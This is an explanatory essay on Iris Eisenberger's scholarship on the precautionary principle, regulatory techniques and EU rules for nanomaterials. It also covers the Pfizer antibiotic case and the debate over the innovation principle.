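# Iris Eisenberger on the precautionary principle and the legal governance of technological risk

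## Precaution and technological risk in European public law

Iris Eisenberger, born in Graz in 1972, is an Austrian legal scholar who studies how constitutional and administrative law deal with new technology. She studied law in Graz and Valladolid, worked in the constitutional service of the Austrian Federal Chancellery, and took a master's degree in political theory at the London School of Economics. Between 2007 and 2010 she held a fellowship in Florence, Freiburg and at Harvard, where she visited the Program on Science, Technology and Society. She completed her habilitation, the traditional qualification for a professorship in Austria, at Vienna in 2014. She took up chairs at Vienna's University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences (BOKU) in 2016, at Graz in 2020 and at the University of Vienna in 2022, where she is Professor of Innovation and Public Law. Her University of Vienna staff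 page, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Iris Eisenberger, M.Sc. (LSE)*, lists innovation and technology law and fundamental rights among her subjects. Her main book, *Innovation im Recht* (2016), does not study risk precaution in detail, so her views on precaution have to be drawn from her writing on particular technologies, which builds on a body of European law and a dispute about that law.

### From hazard prevention to precaution

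Lawyers in Austria and Germany use the term hazard prevention (*Gefahrenabwehr*) for state action against harm that is sufficiently likely on existing knowledge. For example, toxicologists know that a solvent in wood varnish damages the liver above a certain concentration in workshop air, so an inspector who measures that concentration can order ventilation or stop the work.

Now suppose the manufacturer switches to a related compound. Two animal studies point to the same liver damage, a third finds none, and nobody has followed exposed workers for long enough to tell. The inspector can no longer show that harm is likely. Under hazard prevention alone, she would have to wait, perhaps until workers fell ill. The precautionary principle (*Vorsorgeprinzip*) lets authorities act against a plausible risk of serious harm before scientists have established whether the risk exists. As a result, authorities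 will sometimes restrict a product that later proves harmless.

People who argue about precaution often blur the line between precaution and hazard prevention. Spranger's legal opinion for Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation, *Gutachterliche Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex Kohärenzprinzip und Innovationsprinzip* (2020), cites industry advocates who would give precaution priority wherever a real danger exists. Spranger replies that a real danger triggers hazard prevention, and precaution then has no role.

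According to Stirling's *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), the precautionary principle matured as a legal principle in West German environmental policy in the 1980s. In 1992 it was included in the United Nations' Rio Declaration, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

### The tests in EU law

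Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires the Union's environmental policy to aim at a high level of protection and to rest on the precautionary principle, but the Treaty does not define the principle. The idea predates the Treaty's wording. In *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law*, Reins and Ala-Lahti (2025) find its substance in judgments from 1983, in which the Court of Justice let states take protective measures under scientific uncertainty if the measures were proportionate, necessary and non-discriminatory.

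The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) provides non-binding guidance. It extends the principle beyond the environment to human, animal and plant health. The principle applies only when potentially harmful effects have been identified and a scientific evaluation has left the risk too uncertain to determine. The response is then a political decision, which may be to do nothing, fund research or warn the public. The Commission adds that a minority scientific view deserves attention if the scientists who hold it are credible.

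The leading judgment, *Pfizer* (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that doctors also use against human infections. Denmark banned the additive after its veterinary laboratory warned that bacteria in livestock could become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and held that a full risk assessment had to wait for figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. When the Danish authorities submitted a further study, on live rats, the committee replied that it contained nothing new. In December 1998 the Council of the EU nevertheless withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

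The Court of First Instance, today's General Court, upheld the ban on 11 September 2002. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court did not require the Council to have conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific verification. Before acting, the institutions must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from advisers who meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. They may depart from their own committee's opinion only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific level. The institutions then decide how much risk society should accept, and the judges intervene only in cases of manifest error.

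These tests are stricter on procedure than on substance, and even the procedural requirements are flexible. In the companion case, *Alpharma*, the Commission had never consulted the committee on the antibiotic in question, bacitracin zinc. According to Segnana, the court accepted the ban anyway because the committee had already given opinions on the other antibiotics and reliable international and national bodies had reported on resistance in general. A suspicion therefore needs some scientific support to be more than "purely hypothetical", but it does not need a study of the particular product by the responsible committee. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024), a law firm's note on pesticides, still repeats the "purely hypothetical" formula and adds that nobody may make the adoption or lifting of a measure depend on proof that there is no risk at all, since science can hardly supply such proof.

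### How proportionality limits the measure

Even when an authority may act, proportionality, a general principle of EU law, limits what it may do. A measure must be suitable for its aim, there must be no equally effective but less onerous alternative, and the burden must not be excessive overall. An authority that suspects that a new varnish solvent is harmful could ban it, cap its concentration, require extraction fans or order further studies. If fans protect workers as well as a ban would, the ban fails the second test. If they do not, the ban may still fail the third, for instance where the feared harm is slight and a whole trade depends on the product.

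According to the European Commission, precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk. A total ban will sometimes be disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response. Decision-makers have to compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including non-monetary costs, and give health more weight than economic interests. They must also consider harm that would surface only after ten or twenty years. Measures stay in place while the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and authorities must re-examine them as knowledge grows. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. For other products, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer only case by case.

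The second step compares how well different measures would work, which requires the same knowledge whose absence prompted the precaution. The European Commission mentions this difficulty only in passing, conceding that an incomplete assessment may leave few options open. Proportionality therefore restrains a precautionary ban least where ignorance is greatest, and much then depends on the duty to review. The regulation in *Pfizer* described the ban as an interim measure that further investigation might change.

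### What technology assessment can and cannot settle

Some of the knowledge these tests require comes from technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions. In Austria, the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) of the Academy of Sciences does this work. It took part in RECIPES, an EU-funded project on precaution and innovation. The project's guidance deals with "uncertain risks", which are threats for which nobody can confidently quantify the size of the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

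ITA's *Precaution for Innovation* (2023) divides the application of the precautionary principle into six phases. Developers and public bodies first tie innovation to stated values and try to foresee and reduce risks. Early warning and the assessment of suspected risks come next, then the choice of measures, then monitoring. In most of these phases, assessors can tell a lawmaker what is known and unknown, who would gain from a technology and who would bear the harm. They can also show why experts disagree. Stirling notes that in fields such as energy, chemicals and genetic modification, equally authoritative studies reach very different results because they start from different assumptions. Knowing those assumptions helps a lawmaker judge which disputes more research might resolve.

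Science alone cannot settle the fifth phase, the choice of measures. Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. A microbiologist could not determine whether to reserve these drugs for future patients and deny farmers a growth promoter they wanted. The *Pfizer* court held that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." Segnana agrees, arguing that only political bodies can judge whether society should accept an uncertain risk.

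### Does precaution suppress innovation or steer it?

Durodié (2024), in *How the EU strangles innovation*, written for the think tank MCC Brussels, wants the EU to abandon the precautionary principle outright and does not think better balancing would be enough. He argues that inaction has unforeseen consequences too, and that growth often depends on people taking calculated risks. One could add that a regulator can count the people a bad product injures but not those an abandoned product would have helped, so the visible errors all push towards refusal. Durodié also argues that authorities rarely carry out the reviews they promise, so rules only tighten. He counts 135 EU legal acts over twenty years that invoked the principle directly. His deepest objection is that precaution moves authority from voters to unelected officials and experts, and gives activists leverage in the courts.

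Part of this criticism does not apply to current law. Durodié condenses the Rio wording into "action without evidence is justified", which *Pfizer* forbids. The facts of that case also do not fit the charge of rule by experts, because the political institutions went further than their scientific advisers, although he could answer that the Commission and the Council are not much closer to the voter. The count of 135 acts measures how often lawmakers cited the principle, not how many products Europe lost. But the complaint about reviews is serious, because the case for provisional bans depends heavily on reviews taking place, and a duty to review does not show that they do.

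Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, argues that conventional risk assessment, the method critics of precaution prefer, applies only where people can list the possible outcomes and give them credible probabilities. Where they cannot, he regards insisting on the method in the name of science as unscientific. Precaution then requires people to gather wider information, examine claimed benefits as closely as alleged risks, and compare all the options, including doing nothing. On innovation, he argues that technologies develop along branching paths, so doubts about one path favour others. He too appeals to democracy, arguing that established industries are best placed to get regulators to adopt their view of a problem and that precaution reopens the choice. He and Durodié both fear that a minority will capture regulation, but they disagree about which minority.

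ITA takes the same position, describing precaution as a compass for innovation in the early phases and a legal safeguard in the later ones. It also insists that any suspicion have empirical support. Its remark that the principle is "not yet enshrined in law" is wrong for EU environmental policy, given Article 191(2), but its proposal to write precaution into more product approval rules does not depend on it. The OECD likewise sees precaution as a way to manage the introduction of new products, with regulators learning from experiments and gradual scaling up.

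How much of this holds depends on whether an alternative line of development exists and whether investors fund it. If they do, precaution redirects innovation, but if they leave the field, Durodié has a point. Todt and Lujan (2014), who defend precaution, grant that it may harm particular fields and drastically alter the course of innovation. They answer that critics think mainly of new products, while innovation also includes changes in organisation and method. That is a fair reply to the claim that precaution stops innovation as such, but it does not address the loss to a company whose product regulators stopped.

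### The legal standing of the innovation principle

Other critics would keep precaution but add a counterweight. In October 2013 twelve chief executives, mostly from chemical and pharmaceutical companies, wrote to the presidents of the Commission, the Parliament and the European Council to propose an innovation principle. It would require lawmakers considering precautionary legislation to take full account of the effect on innovation. The Chemical Industries Association, which represents British producers, gives the best reason for it, arguing that without such a principle only health and the environment receive systematic attention when governments make rules. The principle would not require anyone to ignore a risk, and the proposal had some success. The Commission included the principle in its guidance on preparing legislation, and a recital of the 2021 regulation on Horizon Europe, the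 EU's research programme, refers to it. In 2016 the German government named it alongside precaution in a draft law on genetic engineering.

A Commission think tank argued in 2016 that the innovation principle is implicit in the Treaties, because they promote scientific and technological progress and because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects research, occupation and property. Spranger disagrees, arguing that interpretation can clarify an existing rule but cannot create a new one, and that the Charter, by its own terms, gives the Union no new tasks. He gives freedom of research real weight, but argues that the law already balances it against life, health and the environment by applying the precautionary principle. He concludes that the innovation principle has purely political significance and cannot restrict precaution.

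Reins and Ala-Lahti reach the same conclusion with a less rigid argument. They accept that a principle can become law without a Treaty article, as proportionality did when the Court of Justice applied it long before the Treaties mentioned it. But the innovation principle has neither a Treaty basis nor recognition by the courts. They also call it superfluous, since sustainable development and precaution already cover innovation. This second claim is weaker, because they also warn that the principle's preference for technology-neutral, flexible rules may conflict with the risk thresholds that precaution sets. A principle that can conflict with existing law adds something to it, so it is not superfluous.

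A middle position requires no new legal principle. *The Innovation Principle* (2021), an article in the German journal *ZEuS*, treats openness to innovation as a task for the EU legislature, which should use proportionality to find the form of regulation that serves both innovation and precaution. It recommends comparing alternatives and using experimental legislation, in which lawmakers try out a rule before settling on it.

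## How Eisenberger thinks law steers technology

People who argue over precaution and innovation mostly assume that legal rules can influence the course of technology, but many Austrian legal scholars have denied it. In *Innovation im Recht*, the published version of her habilitation thesis, Eisenberger (2016) argues against their view that technological innovations follow laws of their own and that legislation cannot steer them. The book covers both "the law of innovation and innovation in law", as she describes her work on her University of Vienna profile. It examines the rules that legislators make for new technology and the legal forms they have invented, or put to unusual use, in making them.

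Eisenberger replies to the sceptics by pointing out that legislators have long made technology law and regularly wanted it to have an effect. A sceptic can accept this and still maintain that technology developed regardless of what lawmakers intended. But Eisenberger also sets out to show that legislators use their techniques deliberately and systematically, and that these techniques actually steer technology. Whether they do has to be checked case by case, and her own study of an EU code of conduct gives the sceptics some support.

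One can reject the sceptics without having great confidence in legislation. The historian Dommann (2005), who studies how law absorbs new techniques, distances herself from both technological determinism and blind faith in law. Eisenberger likewise devotes part of her book to the limits of steering. In Germany, Hoffmann-Riem took up the same subject in the same year. His 885-page *Innovation und Recht* (2016) examines how law influences the origin and implementation of innovations, including social ones. Eisenberger focuses more narrowly on administrative law written for particular technologies, and within it on the recurring legal forms she calls regulatory techniques (*Regelungstechniken*).

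### Seven aims of technology law

Eisenberger sorts technology law into seven paradigms according to what legislators want to achieve. In the first, rationalisation, legislators regulated the production of machines and tools mainly to make products and processes more rational, for instance by having manufacturers cut screws to the same thread. With industrial mass production, hazard prevention became more important, and the law aimed to protect life and health. Inspections of steam boilers are a typical case.

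Nuclear power and gene technology led to the paradigm of risk precaution. According to Eisenberger, legislators following this paradigm use law to acquire missing knowledge and weigh opposing interests, so that conflicts are avoided or at least proceed in an orderly way. This account covers the purpose of precautionary law but not how much suspicion justifies a ban, which was the issue in *Pfizer*.

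The other four paradigms have less to do with physical danger. Under the paradigm of innovation promotion, legislators try to encourage new products, for example by defining a new class of materials so that manufacturers know which rules apply. Under the ethics paradigm, lawmakers respond to research that blurs the lines between human, animal and machine. When biologists combine human and animal cells in one organism, people may no longer be sure which norms apply, and the law is meant to guide them. Under the socio-economic paradigm, lawmakers ask whether society can bear a technology's consequences. An example would be a rule that let a minister refuse a safe harvesting robot because it would ruin small farms. The last paradigm is democratisation. Eisenberger's example is the internet, which is so large and complex that individuals disappear in it. Lawmakers respond by giving them a say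 in how the technology develops.

She studies only these last four in detail because legal scholars had already written a great deal about rationalisation, hazard prevention and risk precaution. Her choice does not imply that precaution matters less.

The seven paradigms also overlap. Eisenberger discusses labelling duties for nanomaterials under democratisation. But in a 2013 dossier for the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung (ITA), she, Sabine Greßler and Michael Nentwich explain that lawmakers increasingly turn to information when they know too little to impose prohibitions or commands. Precaution applies in the same situation, so a label can both give consumers a say and serve as a mild measure against an uncertain risk.

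### What the techniques do and whom they empower

Eisenberger's central claim is that choosing a technique, whatever its purpose, also shifts the power to decide and, with it, the authority to interpret a rule.

Definitions are a more powerful technique than they appear, because whoever defines "nanomaterial" determines which manufacturers have to comply with the rules for it. Parliament can write the definition into the statute or let an authority fill it in later, so Eisenberger examines how far lawmakers may delegate that power. Statutory aims, the clauses in which legislators state a law's purpose, work more indirectly. If the aims include both public safety and the promotion of research, the official who applies the law has to reconcile them and gains some discretion in doing so.

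When a legislature bans something, it makes the decision itself. Eisenberger distinguishes between bans on innovation in national law, bans on exploiting results, and EU rules that only deny funding to certain research. These funding rules are bans only in a loose sense, because researchers may continue with other money, but they are effective where no other money exists. Ethics clauses, which Eisenberger finds in research, medical and product law, require a project to be ethically acceptable without defining what that means, so someone else, often an ethics commission, has to decide.

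Social-compatibility clauses do the same for effects on society, and Eisenberger distinguishes those that govern research from those that govern marketing. Technology clauses refer to a technical benchmark such as the "state of the art". This spares parliament from amending the statute whenever filters improve, but it also means that engineers largely determine what a factory owner has to install.

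Labelling duties pass part of the decision to the buyer. According to the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung dossier, consumers take part in assessing and managing risk through what they buy. It is doubtful that this gives them much power. The dossier notes that a label's effect depends on what people associate with the technology, and the industry fears that shoppers will read "nano" as a warning. A shopper who avoids a sun cream for that reason influences the market without assessing any risk.

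The remaining technique is a "democracy principle" in administrative law, a phrase Eisenberger puts in quotation marks. In constitutional law, democracy means above all that elected representatives make the laws. In the administrative version, affected people and organisations take part in decisions on a technology. They can contribute knowledge that officials lack, but they are not elected, and well-funded organisations find it easier to take part.

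Constitutional and EU law leave legislators wide political discretion, and Eisenberger asks when they exceed it. She is especially interested in cases where legislators justify a rule, or the absence of one, with arguments drawn from the technology itself. For example, a minister who says that nobody can regulate the internet is presenting a political choice as a technical fact. Under Eisenberger's approach, lawyers can test a decision not to regulate as well as a decision to regulate.

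### Rules written by private standards bodies

Her question about power is most pressing for technical standards. In product law, legislators often set only a general requirement, such as that a machine must be safe. Private bodies then write detailed specifications, and a manufacturer can show that it meets the requirement by following them. Eisenberger calls this technique "standards as an offer" (*Normen als Angebot*) because the manufacturer may choose to prove safety in another way. She classes it under the promotion of innovation, but besides its effect on innovation she also assesses deficits in the rule of law and problems of democracy and the separation of powers. In 2015 she also published an essay on rule-making by private parties, *Regelbildung durch Private*, which is listed in the University of Graz's *Verzeichnis der Publikationen*.

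Technical standards would understandably worry a constitutional lawyer. Members of parliament debate a statute in public, anyone can read it free of charge, and a constitutional court can strike it down, whereas experts, many of them employed by the companies concerned, negotiate a standard in committee, and the standards body usually sells the text. Following the standard is also less voluntary than it looks, because a small manufacturer that departs from it has to pay for its own proof of safety and so will probably comply.

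The opposing argument is that the state lacks the engineers to write thousands of specifications and keep them current. *Private Regierungen in der Techniksteuerung* reports that many people regard private standardisation as a prime example of how to relieve the state, while others doubt that such "private governments" are effective and legitimate. It examines how public authorities influence the procedure private bodies use to make standards. Such influence is promising because a legislator who cannot judge how thick a machine guard should be can still require that workers' representatives sit on the committee. But Eisenberger's objection remains, since even a balanced committee is not accountable to voters.

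### The EU code of conduct for nanotechnology research

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 7 February 2008 on a code of conduct* (2008) shows several of these techniques in practice. It was the EU's first legal measure specifically for nanotechnology, which deals with matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. It is soft law, which guides conduct without binding anyone. Eisenberger and Nentwich analysed it in a dossier that the website Nanowerk published as *The EU code of conduct for nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2013).

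The code has seven principles, among them precaution, innovation and democracy. Under precaution, researchers should keep nano-objects out of the human body, food and consumer products until long-term safety studies exist. Under democracy, everyone with a stake in the research should be able to take part in decisions about it, including what researchers study. In an ethics clause, the Commission also asks funding bodies and states not to support research that could violate fundamental rights or "fundamental ethical principles".

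Some lawyers doubted that the Commission could issue such a text, because the EU has only narrow powers over research. Eisenberger and Nentwich cite an early opinion on the code, Vöneky and von Achenbach's *Erste Stellungnahme* (2008), for these doubts, which arose mainly because the code might bind people in practice despite being non-binding in law. Eisenberger and Nentwich also report the reply that recommendations exist precisely for areas where the EU cannot harmonise national law. They then explain how a non-binding text can acquire legal force. In the Netherlands, the national research funder has to oblige grant recipients by contract to follow the code, so recipients are legally bound by principles that no parliament enacted.

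Eisenberger and Nentwich find it largely unclear which fundamental rights and ethical principles the Commission means. The German word for a researcher's responsibility, *Rechenschaftspflicht*, may also suggest a legal duty to render accounts, while the English "accountability" tends not to. This vagueness is serious because whoever applies such terms also decides what they mean, and in the Dutch case that is first of all the funding body. The essay *Private Rechtsetzung in der Wissenschaft* (2018) describes a wider trend in which more and more public and private actors judge whether research is permissible or deserves support.

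The constitutional limit in this case is freedom of science, which Article 17 of Austria's Basic Law guarantees without reservation. General laws such as criminal law still apply to scientists, but according to the Austrian Constitutional Court the state may not impose restrictions deliberately aimed at this freedom. Eisenberger and Nentwich conclude that parts of the code, such as ethical control of research and bans on funding, would interfere with freedom of science if Austria made them binding. The interference could still be lawful, but Austria would have to justify it.

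The code did little to steer technology. The Nanowerk dossier records no Austrian measure to implement it and no Austrian university that referred to it. After a consultation in 2010, an attempt to revise the code failed, and the member states did not send the annual reports that the Commission had requested. Eisenberger and Nentwich attribute the poor uptake partly to vague wording and partly to the lack of monitoring and penalties.

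This does not prove the sceptics right, since the failure of one non-binding text is weak evidence about binding law. Ruggiu (2015), in *The consolidation process of the EU regulatory framework on nanotechnologies*, sees the code as the high point of a flexible, experimental approach. The consensus behind that approach broke down in 2009, and binding rules followed. Eisenberger also worked on *Cultures and Strategies in the Regulation of Nanotechnology in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, and the EU* (Kurath, Nentwich and colleagues, 2014), which distinguishes three phases between 2000 and 2013, each with a different combination of actors.

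### Who decides about a robot seal?

Eisenberger opens her book with Paro, a fluffy white robot about 50 centimetres long that looks like a baby seal and is meant to help people with dementia and relieve nursing staff. A promotional video shows old people treating it as if it were alive. She finds such inventions both promising and unsettling. She begins by asking who has the authority to decide whether care robots are ethically acceptable, within what limits, and what conditions and procedures the legislature has laid down.

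Suppose a care home in Graz wants to buy ten Paro robots, and a resident's daughter objects that the staff would be deceiving her mother. If no special rule exists, the management decides, subject to the resident's own wishes. The provincial parliament could take the decision away from the home, because the Austrian provinces legislate on care homes. It could not regulate everything about Paro, since most product rules come from the federal government and the EU.

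Any rule would also have to respect the fundamental rights of several parties. The resident has a right to dignity and a private life, which may count against the robot or, if she enjoys its company, in favour of it. The home and the manufacturer can invoke their freedom to do business. A ban on selling Paro would restrict the free movement of goods, so it would have to be proportionate and rest on a ground that EU law recognises, such as health or public morality. A clause that merely allowed "ethically acceptable" robots might fail because Austrian constitutional law requires statutes to be definite enough to guide the authorities that apply them.

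The procedure then depends heavily on the technique lawmakers choose. Under an ethics clause, a commission might hear the daughter, a doctor and, as far as possible, the resident. Under a technical standard, engineers can specify how to test the battery and the fur, but they have no special competence to judge whether comforting someone with an imitation animal is deceitful. A label would inform the home, which buys the seal, but not the woman holding it. Some techniques would therefore give the decision to people poorly placed to make it, though this doesn't establish whether the home should use Paro.

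### What a legislator can take from the book

Eisenberger wants to describe which techniques legislators typically use, how they differ and how they spread. She says she is not looking for the "right" or "optimal" technique, which might frustrate a member of parliament who has to choose between a ban and a labelling requirement.

Despite that disclaimer, the book is useful to her. Eisenberger describes and assesses each technique, then sets out the conditions under which legislators may use it. At the end, she also asks whether the techniques achieve their aims and what unintended effects they have. So our member of parliament learns what she may lawfully do and who will gain influence if she does it. Eisenberger does not rank the techniques or offer a measure of how much risk to accept. She accepts that a constitutionally permissible choice may be irrational or ineffective. That is consistent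 with her concern about who decides, because a constitutional lawyer who struck out every unwise law would be taking over the legislature's job.

Rainer Niemann, a professor of accounting and taxation who led a research group on regulation with Eisenberger in Graz, is more willing than she is to prescribe what the law should do. In *Smart Regulation*, a volume edited by Leyens, Eisenberger and Niemann (2021), he proposes that the law should in principle permit new technologies if their risks seem manageable. As a warning, he cites Britain's Red Flag Act, which from 1865 to 1896 required a person to walk in front of motor vehicles with a red flag. He admits that this was probably better than a total ban at the time, but thinks that such a rule stresses a technology's risks and largely neglects its opportunities. His proposal gives legislators a starting point, which Eisenberger's book does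 not. But someone still has to decide which risks are "manageable", and that requires first answering her question about authority and procedure.

Her question about effects is harder to answer, because close reading of statutes cannot show whether an ethics clause reduces fear or a label increases acceptance. That requires evidence of how people behaved afterwards, which may not exist for new technologies. In their preface to a later *Smart Regulation* volume, Wendland, Eisenberger and Niemann (2023) write that evidence is regularly lacking when challenges are new, and that advice to regulators needs a sound theory before it turns to data. A legislator who follows this advice will often have to act on an untested theory, and should then plan to check the results.

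In their *Einleitung* to a 2017 book on autonomous driving, Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger raise a more basic question, whether law can remain effective if it no longer attributes conduct to human beings. The techniques in *Innovation im Recht* all depend on people who can respond to a rule, such as a researcher who applies for funding, a manufacturer who follows a standard or a shopper who reads a label. If a self-driving vehicle causes harm through behaviour it learned on the road and no engineer foresaw, lawmakers first have to decide who is responsible.

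## Rules for nanomaterials, gene editing and glyphosate under incomplete knowledge

When nobody knows how dangerous a product is, lawmakers still have to choose what kind of rule to write and who should write it. Eisenberger has worked on this problem for nanomaterials, gene-edited plants and the weedkiller glyphosate. In September 2017 she lectured in Linz on risk decisions in environmental law in general, according to Universität Wien's *Verzeichnis der Vorträge und der organisierten Veranstaltungen*. Her publication list at the University of Graz, which runs to December 2019, does not include a printed version of the lecture.

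### How the EU came to write rules for nanomaterials

Particles smaller than 100 nanometres can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, partly because they have far more surface for their volume. These differences make nanomaterials useful in sun creams and paints, and may also make some of them harmful. Most chemicals law, however, distinguishes between substances and ignores particle size.

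In *Nano Regulation in the European Union*, a 2010 dossier for the Institute of Technology Assessment, Eisenberger and four colleagues trace how EU policy changed. In 2004 the Commission wanted to regulate within existing provisions. In 2007 it acknowledged that the lack of data on health and environmental risks was a crucial problem, but in 2008 it still considered existing legislation sufficient. The European Parliament disagreed, and in April 2009 it called for new rules and for the principle "no data, no market", under which manufacturers may not sell a material without safety data. By that autumn the Commission had accepted that the law on chemicals, cosmetics and food needed changes. Eisenberger and her colleagues regard the Parliament's resolution as the turning point.

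REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, shows why the existing law fell short. Companies must register a substance only if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year, and they need a chemical safety report only from ten tonnes. A company that makes 800 kilograms of a new nanopowder a year therefore doesn't have to register it, and one that makes nine tonnes must register it but doesn't need the report. Nanoparticles weigh very little, so thresholds in tonnes are a poor guide to exposure. A company that had already registered the bulk form of a substance only had to update its file. Since 2020 REACH has required registrants to describe the nanoforms of their substances, but the one-tonne threshold remains.

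Workplace law had a different weakness. Austrian employers must identify hazards, including those from nanomaterials, and protect their staff from them. But in a second dossier, for the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung (2010), the same five authors point out that this duty has no effect where the hazards are still unknown, as they were in most cases at the time. They see this as a practical problem more than a drafting error, since employers had no reliable way to measure exposure and did not know whether ordinary protective equipment worked. They suspect that chemicals law is the better place to address the problem. That seems right, because an employer who buys a powder can hardly test its toxicity, whereas a rule like "no data, no market" makes the manufacturer produce the missing data before selling it.

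Heselhaus (2010), in *Nanomaterials and the Precautionary Principle in the EU*, makes the stronger legal claim that precaution obliges the EU to act on nanomaterials and that merely monitoring them is not enough. He also proposes sharing the cost of basic toxicological research, because it is unclear whether the polluter-pays principle can apply before anyone has shown that nanomaterials pollute. But he concedes that precaution leaves the legislature wide discretion and does not fix a level of protection. The duty he derives rules out doing nothing, but it does not determine whether lawmakers should set up a register or impose a ban.

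Eisenberger and her colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that existing law can in principle cope with known hazards but needs specific amendments, preferably at EU level, because internal market rules limit what one country can achieve alone. They also find that the law increasingly shifts risk management onto private business, which they consider a problem for smaller companies.

The EU's first specific rules for nanomaterials differed between food additives and cosmetics. The regulation on food additives was the first binding EU law to mention nanotechnology. Under it, an approved additive whose particle size changes significantly counts as a different additive and needs a new or amended entry in the EU's list. The cosmetics regulation requires manufacturers to notify the Commission of products containing nanomaterials and to label them.

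### When is a powder a nanomaterial?

All these rules depend on how they define a nanomaterial. The cosmetics regulation covered intentionally made materials that were insoluble or biopersistent and measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. In their labelling dossier for the Institute of Technology Assessment (2012), Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich call this range rather rigid and note that it ignores a material's properties. The food labelling rules adopted in 2011 had no lower size limit and included larger structures that kept properties typical of the nanoscale. The Commission recommended a third definition the same year, which the biocides regulation adopted. It classifies a material as a nanomaterial if at least 50% of its particles, counted by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres.

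In 2019, Miernicki, Eisenberger and three co-authors returned to the subject in *Nature Nanotechnology* with an article on the legal and practical challenges of classifying nanomaterials under regulatory definitions.

Suppose a powder contains 100 spherical particles of equal density, 60 of them 50 nanometres across and 40 of them 500 nanometres across. By number, 60% are nano-sized, so the powder passes the 50% threshold and the rules apply. But the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter, so each large particle weighs as much as 1,000 small ones. The 40 large particles therefore weigh as much as 40,000 small ones, and the nano-sized share by mass is 60 divided by 40,060, or about 0.15%. A law that set its threshold by mass, whether at 50% or 1%, would treat this as an ordinary powder.

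The better measure depends on how the particles cause harm, if they do. Counting them makes sense if single particles do damage by getting into cells, while weighing them makes sense if harm depends on the total mass. In 2010 Eisenberger and her colleagues listed the right unit of measurement among the open questions of workplace protection, so lawmakers had to choose before scientists knew which was correct. Counting is the more cautious choice for a powder like this one, but it is harder to enforce because a laboratory has to measure individual particles, including those stuck together in clumps, rather than just weigh a sample.

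The Commission revised its recommendation in June 2022. It kept the count by number and the 50% threshold, but limited the definition to solid particles and dropped a clause that had allowed a threshold as low as 1% where concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it. It also excluded materials with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. The powder in the example has about 12, so it remains a nanomaterial. If the 40 large particles measured 2,000 nanometres, the figure would fall to about 3. The powder would still be 60% nano-sized by number, so it would be a nanomaterial under the 2011 definition, but the 2022 definition would exclude it. The newer text is easier to apply and leaves less room for caution in doubtful cases.

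The choice of definition is therefore partly political. The cosmetics regulation lets the Commission, working with a committee, adapt the definition to technical progress. Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich observe that the legislature delegated this power only in part, and infer that it wanted to keep control of a question that is not purely technical.

### Why voluntary labels failed

Labelling gives shoppers a part in managing risk, and the three authors add that in some cases it replaces official controls such as authorisation. Companies and standards bodies first tried voluntary labelling. They had a commercial reason, because sellers were putting the word "nano" on products that probably had nothing to do with nanotechnology, which hurt companies that had paid for real research.

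The schemes attracted few participants. Medium-sized German companies launched a quality seal in January 2008, but by 2012 only two products had received it, and one of those was no longer on sale. The British Standards Institution published labelling guidance in 2007, but industry did not adopt it. A voluntary register described in another dossier from the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung received only twelve forms in two years. Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich blame industry opposition and, probably, a lack of consumer demand. Consumer panels in several countries had asked for labels, but people who say they want information when asked may not look for it when they shop.

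Voluntary claims can also be false. The Australian branch of Friends of the Earth published a list of sunscreens that, according to their manufacturers, contained no nanoparticles. Tests found nanomaterials in some of them, and the organisation had to withdraw the list.

EU law then made nanomaterial labels compulsory for biocides, for cosmetics from July 2013 and for food from December 2014. Manufacturers put the word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient. Only biocide labels must also mention specific risks, so someone buying sun cream learns that it contains nano-sized zinc oxide but not whether this poses a risk. Attempts to extend labelling to electrical devices failed after massive opposition.

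The authors have reservations about this outcome. The EU originally labelled only evidently risky products. If it now labels a few product groups regardless of risk, it treats similar materials unequally and makes risk regulation harder to understand. This is a fair criticism of the inconsistent labelling, but labelling only proven risks would be hazard prevention and would come too late for precaution. When knowledge is missing, a label can do little more than state that the material is present, but that is still of some use because it lets researchers and authorities trace a product if evidence of harm emerges later.

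### The argument over the code of conduct

The 2008 code of conduct for researchers predates all these labelling duties. The Commission had wanted an international instrument but failed to get agreement on one.

There is a reasonable case for such a code. In the consultation paper that preceded it, *Towards a Code of Conduct for Responsible Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies Research*, European Commission officials pointed to gaps in knowledge about exposure and argued that products would succeed only if the public trusted their safety. CORDIS's *Commission launches consultation on responsible nano research* reports that the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, did not want the technology's development to be "delayed, unbalanced or left to chance". A code can be issued before there is enough evidence for a statute, and it can be revised quickly. The Commission planned to revise this one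 every two years. It also presented its *Code of Conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2008) as a complement to existing regulation, which suggests that researchers had little to fear from it.

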